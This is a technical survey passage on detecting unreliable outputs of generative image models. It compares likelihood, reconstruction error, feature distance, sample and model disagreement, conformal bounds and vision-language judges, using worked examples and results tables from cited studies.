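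The table gives AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar images with Glow. Values below 0.5 mean that the signal ranks the images the wrong way round.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 (other everyday subjects) | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 |

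The correction helps most with very simple images and much less with ordinary photographs of new subjects, which are closer to the yak in the street. The corrected score for CIFAR-100 was only 0.535 with an autoregressive model in place of Glow. The correction also measures familiarity, not ambiguity, so a plaster crop would pass if the training data contained enough plaster.

Newer models have the same bias toward simple images. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 test images by likelihood or a similar density estimate. A diffusion model's ranking correlated at 0.76 with how well the images compress as JPEGs. A Glow model trained on one complex photograph produced nearly the usual ranking (correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two points in training), so simple training images are not the cause. A correction modelled on that of Serrà and colleagues left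 the bias largely in place. The one exception was DINOv2, a network that learns image features without labels, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the small size of the test images explains this exception. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports the same bias in a form of flow matching.

Conditioning the model on a class label does little to fix this. A label that picks one of ten classes can raise an image's log-likelihood by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats (natural-log units), while the log-likelihoods of images are in the thousands. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained a flow that could also classify CIFAR-10 with about 84% accuracy, but photographs paired with the most probable wrong label had nearly the same range of likelihoods as correctly labelled ones.

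Fetaya and colleagues also blended 1,179 pairs of photographs from different classes. Every blend passed a likelihood threshold that about 21% of real test photographs failed. Blending tends to reduce contrast, so the higher likelihood of simple images may be part of the reason. With handwritten digits, only 0.5% of pairs passed at every stage of the blend. When the researchers put the digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds, the blends passed much as the photograph blends had. A detailed input such as a label map can affect the likelihood far more than a class label can, so these results may not fully apply to image-to-image models.

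### Reconstruction error

A GAN doesn't calculate likelihoods, but a developer can search for the output closest to a given image, as Bau and colleagues did, and measure the remaining difference. If the generator has learned what birds look like, it should reconstruct birds well and everything else badly. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, tested this with several GANs that had good FIDs, including a StyleGAN-XL trained only on photographs of blue herons.

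Their search recovered generated images almost perfectly, but the error for real training images was about ten times as large. For a photograph of a bird, the search returned a realistic but different bird. Many photographs of sports cars had about the same error as the birds. Images of a single colour and some of the house numbers had lower errors than the birds.

The reconstructions kept the overall layout but replaced or removed the main object, such as the car. The error stays low even when the generator cannot draw the object, because the background covers much of the picture.

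Friedman and Weiss then used reconstruction error to detect two kinds of outliers, single-colour images and house numbers. Most GANs did worse than chance, whether the researchers compared pixels or used the perceptual distance LPIPS. A much simpler baseline, the LPIPS distance from each test image to its nearest neighbour in the training set, beat chance on every dataset.

Distance to the closest output ignores how often the generator makes similar images. The researchers therefore also estimated a likelihood by assuming that each output carries a little random noise:

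$$p(y)=\int p_\sigma\bigl(y\mid G(z)\bigr)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

The integral adds up how well every possible output G(z) explains the image y, weighted by how often its noise input z occurs. The bird generator assigned higher likelihoods to single-colour images and house numbers than to birds. Among the photographs, likelihood fell as variation within 8-by-8-pixel patches rose, and the images with the highest likelihoods had large flat areas and low contrast.

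On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL had better image quality than a diffusion model (an FID of 1.88 against 2.92) but a worse likelihood (7.27 bits per dimension against 2.99). Lower is better on both measures. The bits-per-dimension figures depend on a noise assumption that Friedman and Weiss acknowledge may be too simple.

One objection, suggested by the uniform grey image, is that an image can have a higher likelihood than typical outputs without the model being wrong. To address this, Friedman and Weiss compared the average likelihood of the training images with the normal range for sets of 50 generated images. The training images fell outside that range for every GAN they tested, and in some cases the house numbers were closer to that range than the training images were.

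Both signals work worst on close-ups. A close-up of plaster has little local variation, which raises its likelihood. Its reconstruction error is also likely to be low, because a generator can match a nearly uniform surface without drawing any particular object. A system that treats inputs with high likelihood and low error as reliable would therefore rate the plaster above a detailed photograph that shows the scene.

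Both methods are slow. Each reconstruction starts from the best of about 500 generated images, takes 500 to 750 optimisation steps, and repeats the process about four times. Estimating one likelihood takes the equivalent of about 5,000 such steps in each of four runs.

Diffusion models allow a similar check that adds noise to an image, denoises it and measures the change. *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues, 2024) adapted this check to detect unfamiliar prompts. The ordinary prompts described everyday ImageNet photographs, and the unfamiliar ones described microscope images, satellite images or textures. On textures, the average AUROC was 0.73 with pixel differences but 0.38 with LPIPS. On microscope prompts, the figures were 0.66 and 0.22. The signal is hard to rely on because it reverses with the choice of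 distance. With its original settings, the check also takes about 50 times as much computation as generating one image.

### Distance from the training inputs

The nearest-neighbour baseline that beat the GANs needs no generative model. A developer runs every training input through a pretrained network E, stores the features, and measures how far a new input is from the closest one:

$$d(x)=\min_i\|E(x)-E(x_i)\|.$$

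Other versions measure the distance to the centre of a cluster and scale it by how much the cluster varies in each direction.

*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared several such detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. SSD measures distances to clusters of features. CSI combines several measurements of the features from a network trained without labels.

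| Unfamiliar images | Glow likelihood | SSD | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.069 | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.542 | 0.780 | 0.890 |
| House numbers, hardest generated examples | 0.000 | 0.479 | 0.893 |
| Celebrity faces, hardest generated examples | 0.036 | 0.288 | 0.484 |

For the last two rows, the researchers trained a GAN on the unfamiliar images and searched its outputs for those that each detector rated most familiar. These are worst cases, not typical inputs, but they show that a detector with a nearly perfect score on one test set can still fail badly on other images. SSD took 7.8 seconds to check 10,000 images on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 94 seconds for Glow and 267 for CSI.

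*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) also combines feature distance with likelihood. It disturbs each input more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of familiar images, and the flow then calculates a likelihood for the disturbed image. This restored the correct order on standard tests, even when the flow received noise instead of the image. The comparison with the stored images therefore seems to provide most of the useful information.

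Feature distance is well suited to detecting the yak if the pretrained network has learned features that separate yaks from other large animals. It could still miss a small yak in an ordinary street, because most of the image is familiar. The developer also has to measure the input's feature distance, because the output would look familiar if the generator replaced the yak with a hedge.

A small distance to the training set provides little reassurance for an input with little content. A plaster crop may have thousands of close neighbours there, from houses, hospitals and garages. The distance would be large only if the crop were also unusual, for example by showing the grain at an unfamiliar scale.

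Researchers also apply feature distance to outputs. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* tested a version called the realism score on 12,000 images from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Keeping the 10,000 highest-scoring images improved FID to 8.24, compared with 9.46 for a random selection. Precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in feature space, rose from 61% to 70%. But recall, which measures variety, fell from 74% to 69%, so the filter may also have discarded good images of unusual kinds.

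### Disagreement between samples

A conditional generator that samples can reveal ambiguity if the developer runs it several times. Suppose ten outputs for the grey crop show six walls, three skies and one elephant. The entropy of these shares measures how spread out they are:

$$H=-(0.6\ln0.6+0.3\ln0.3+0.1\ln0.1)\approx0.90\text{ nats}.$$

Three equally common answers would give an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, and ten identical answers would give 0. The system can therefore warn the user that the crop does not determine the scene. However, the samples may not include every possible answer. If the true probability of an elephant is 0.1, there is a 35% chance that ten samples contain none.

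Entropy does not reveal a substitution that the model makes every time. If a face model puts a human face on a cat in all ten samples, the entropy is zero, the same as for a familiar portrait that it completes correctly. A GAN that ignores its noise input also gives zero entropy for every input, including the grey crop.

Someone has to decide which outputs count as the same answer. Pixel differences are a poor guide because two images of walls can differ in colour and lighting, while a wall and a sky can both be grey. Franchi and colleagues compared two images for each prompt, using either pixels or LPIPS, and averaged the results over four text-to-image models. The table gives AUROCs for separating each group of prompts from ordinary ones.

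| Prompts | Pixel difference | LPIPS difference |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope images | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Satellite images | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Textures | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Vague prompts | 0.59 | 0.51 |

For microscope and satellite images, the two outputs usually differed less than for ordinary prompts. Perhaps the models drew similar patterns each time, just as a model can repeat the same substitution. The weak result for vague prompts is more surprising, since ambiguity should make samples vary. But the vague prompts still named a category, and ordinary detailed prompts also leave colours and positions open. Comparing the appearance of two samples is also a cruder test than comparing the labels of ten, as in the example.

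### Disagreement between models

Models trained separately may substitute different things for an unfamiliar object. Suppose one model always turns the yak into a hedge and another always turns it into a van. Each model agrees with itself perfectly, but the two disagree with each other. *EMoE* uses a standard formula that separates these two kinds of disagreement. With θ for the parameters of a model, the variance of an output value y is

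$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\theta)\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}_\theta\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,\theta]\bigr).$$

The first term is the average variation between samples from the same model, and the second is the variation between the models' averages.

Suppose the pixel next to the grey crop has a brightness of 40 if it shows a wall, 80 if it shows sky and 20 if it shows an elephant. If two models both sample these with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, each model's output has an average of 50 and a variance of 420, so the first term is 420 and the second is 0. For the yak, suppose one model always produces a hedge with a brightness of 30 and the other always produces a van with a brightness of 70. Neither model's output varies, but their averages differ, so the first term is 0 and the second is 400. The total is about the same in both cases, so the two terms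 must be reported separately to show which problem caused it.

Training several large models is expensive. *EMoE* puts the cost of training a comparable diffusion model at about 150,000 GPU-hours, or $600,000. The method instead combines four public checkpoints into one model, starts each from the same noise, and measures how much they disagree after one denoising step. Using the same noise removes the ordinary variation between samples.

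In a test on 10,000 English prompts and their Finnish translations, this disagreement separated the two languages with an AUROC of 0.739. The images matched the Finnish prompts much less well than the English ones. Within English, an automatic score for how well images matched their prompts fell only slightly, from 31.58 in the quarter with the least disagreement to 31.22 in the quarter with the most.

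*Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* avoids extra training by making random changes to the last layer of one model. The size of the changes depends on how tightly the training data constrains each parameter. It then generates five more images from the same noise and compares their features in CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. On the same ImageNet test, keeping the 10,000 images with the least disagreement lowered FID from 9.46 to 7.89. Precision rose to only 64%, below the 70% reached with the realism score.

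An earlier method that measured disagreement in pixels mostly flagged cluttered backgrounds and rated images with plain backgrounds as reliable. The CLIP version was much less sensitive to background, although the paper reports no test on close-ups. Its default settings require 250 network evaluations beyond the usual 50. A reduced version needs only 25 extra evaluations and lost little of the improvement when tested on another model.

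These comparisons can miss an error, because models trained on images of the same streets may all replace a yak with a hedge. Small changes to one model's last layer are even less likely to produce a different substitution.

### Calibrated error bounds

Conformal prediction turns an uncertain signal into a bound on error by testing it on examples with known answers. *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformalized Generative Models* (2025) applies it to enlarged images. A model produces an uncertainty map, for example from the variation between repeated outputs, and the system marks each pixel as trusted if its uncertainty is below a threshold τ. The developer chooses τ using n calibration images with known high-resolution versions.

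Let $r_i(\tau)$ be the largest error in the trusted part of calibration image i, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer takes the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n r_i(\tau)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where α is the target. For a target of 0.1 and 99 calibration images, the errors may add up to at most 9. With only nine images they must add up to 0, so the system may end up trusting almost nothing.

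The guarantee is that the expected error on the next image is at most α. It holds for any generator and any uncertainty map, but only if the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that their order carries no information. Random draws from one source meet this condition. If the calibration images are all street photographs and the new image shows a yak, the condition fails because the content reveals which image came last.

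Even a valid guarantee applies only to the average error over all inputs. Suppose yaks appear in 1% of the images, and the error is 1 on each of those and averages 0.09 on the rest. The overall average is 0.0991, within the target of 0.1, although the system fails on every yak. If a farm starts using the system and half the images show yaks, the average rises to 0.545. *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution* (2026) lists the size of the calibration set, this averaging and the need for exchangeability as limitations of its guarantees.

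*CARM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how seasonal change affects a system that sharpens daily satellite maps of chlorophyll in the South China Sea. A fixed threshold kept the average error at 0.099, just under the target of 0.10, but the error exceeded the target on 43.5% of days. With an average so close to the target, many days above it would be normal even without seasonal change. But the error also stayed near or above the target for long periods, when a user relying on the system would have had repeated bad results.

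Their remedy updates the threshold as true measurements arrive. It combines several thresholds that adapt at different speeds and gives more weight to those with better recent results. This reduced the share of days above the target to 9.4%, but it also cut the trusted area from 57.5% to 41.7% of the map. The method needs the true high-resolution map seven days later. An outpainting service usually does not receive the true surroundings of a user's photograph, so it cannot update its threshold this way.

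### Checking the output against the input

A generator's output should be consistent with its input. In super-resolution, a program can check this by shrinking the output and comparing it with the small input image. The check is easy if the developer knows how the input lost its detail, but that is often unclear for real photographs.

The check catches outputs that contradict the input, such as a face with the wrong overall colour, but not errors that disappear when the image shrinks. If the model replaces an input pixel of brightness 50 with four pixels, four values of 50 pass, but so do two of 0 and two of 100, because both sets average 50. The poor animal restorations in the benchmark by Denker and colleagues passed a similar check for the same reason. The check is weaker in outpainting, where a system that copies the known pixels into the output passes automatically.

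To check text-to-image models, Franchi and colleagues had a vision-language model caption each output and a program compare the caption with the prompt. If the prompt is for a yak in a city street and the caption describes only a hedge, the missing word shows that the model drew something else. They used recall, the share of the prompt's words that appear in the caption, to detect unfamiliar content. The AUROC was 0.91 for microscope images and 0.89 for satellite images, far better than comparing two samples, but only 0.57 for textures, which they suggest the models may have trained on. GPT-4 wrote the ordinary prompts and another model wrote the unfamiliar ones, so differences in writing style may also have affected the scores.

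Precision, the share of the caption's words that appear in the prompt, detected vague prompts with an AUROC of 1.00. This is less impressive than it looks because the vague prompts were only a few words long, so almost any full caption would contain many words that they lacked. A measure based on the meaning of the words reached only 0.59.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can also compare images directly and rate how much the generator invented. *Hallucination Score* (2025) gave GPT-4o the low-resolution input, the enlarged output and the true image. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of 11 people who scored 276 outputs.

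In a larger test, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, used six super-resolution models to enlarge 90 photographs and had 200 people rate how far the 540 results departed from the true images. They told the raters to ignore differences that were only in sharpness or noise. The table shows how well each automatic measure matched the order of the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Measure | Rank correlation |
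|---|---|
| MUSIQ (quality of the output alone) | −0.01 |
| LPIPS | 0.08 |
| PSNR | 0.16 |
| CLIP feature distance | 0.28 |
| Vision-language model, direct rating | 0.50 |
| Same model with the *Hallucination Score* instructions | 0.54 |
| Same model with detailed questions | 0.62 |
| Small network trained to predict the question-based score | 0.66 |

In the question-based method, the language model writes questions and answers about the true image, then tests whether each answer is still as probable for the output. It also writes questions and answers about the output and tests them on the true image, to find things that appear only in the output. Asking about specific details makes it less likely that the model will miss a changed object because the image looks good overall. The small network is faster because it compares the two images without running the language model.

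All the judges in this test received the true image, so their scores apply to benchmarks but not to live use, where nobody has that image. They also treat any difference from the true image as an error. If the grey crop came from a photograph of an elephant, they will mark a wall as wrong even if a perfect model drew it.

In live use, a judge can compare the output only with the input. It could catch the hedge if it recognises the yak in the original photograph, and a general vision-language model may recognise it even if the generator never trained on yaks. For the grey crop, the input gives the judge no more evidence than it gave the generator.

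### When to withhold an output

Abstention means withholding an output when a signal crosses a threshold. For an ambiguous crop, the system could instead show several results, such as the wall, the sky and the elephant, or ask for a wider photograph. More samples would not help with the yak, so the system should warn the user or pass the photograph to a model with broader training.

A system can use input distance or the *EMoE* signal to abstain before it generates a full image, while sample disagreement and captions require at least one finished output. Combining signals can help when they detect different errors. In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, using model disagreement and the realism score together lowered FID to 7.60, compared with 7.89 and 8.24 when each was used alone.

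When failures are rare, most of a detector's warnings can be false alarms. Suppose 2% of inputs show unfamiliar objects, and a detector flags 90% of them along with 10% of ordinary inputs. Out of 1,000 inputs, it flags 18 unfamiliar ones and 98 ordinary ones, so only about 16% of its warnings are correct. The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, since a missed substitution matters more in a medical scan than in a holiday photograph.

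The table compares the signals on close-ups and unfamiliar scenes. Few studies have tested these signals on close-ups, so some entries are inferred from how a signal works.

| Signal | Low-content input | Semantically novel input | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Usually misses it, because plain images score high | Unreliable, especially for simple images | A separate model, or a slow estimate for a GAN |
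| Likelihood with complexity correction | Flags unfamiliar plain images, not ambiguity | Good for very different images, weaker for similar photographs | Likelihood plus compression |
| Reconstruction error | Usually misses it, because flat areas are easy to match | Weak, because the layout can match without the object | Hundreds or thousands of steps per image |
| Feature distance from training inputs | Misses familiar surfaces | Often catches it, less reliably in a familiar scene | Stored features of the training inputs |
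| Disagreement between samples | Catches it if the model samples varied answers | Misses a repeated substitution | Several generated images |
| Disagreement between models | Small if the models agree on the probabilities | Catches it if the models substitute different things | Several models or an approximation |
| Conformal bound | Depends on the uncertainty map, and holds only on average | Guarantee lapses if such inputs were absent from calibration | Calibration images with known answers |
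| Consistency with the input | Misses it, because many answers fit | Catches contradictions, misses errors that the input cannot reveal | Low if the link from output to input is known |
| Vision-language judge without the true image | May recognise that the input is vague, but cannot identify the right answer | Can catch a substitution if it recognises the object | One or more extra model runs |
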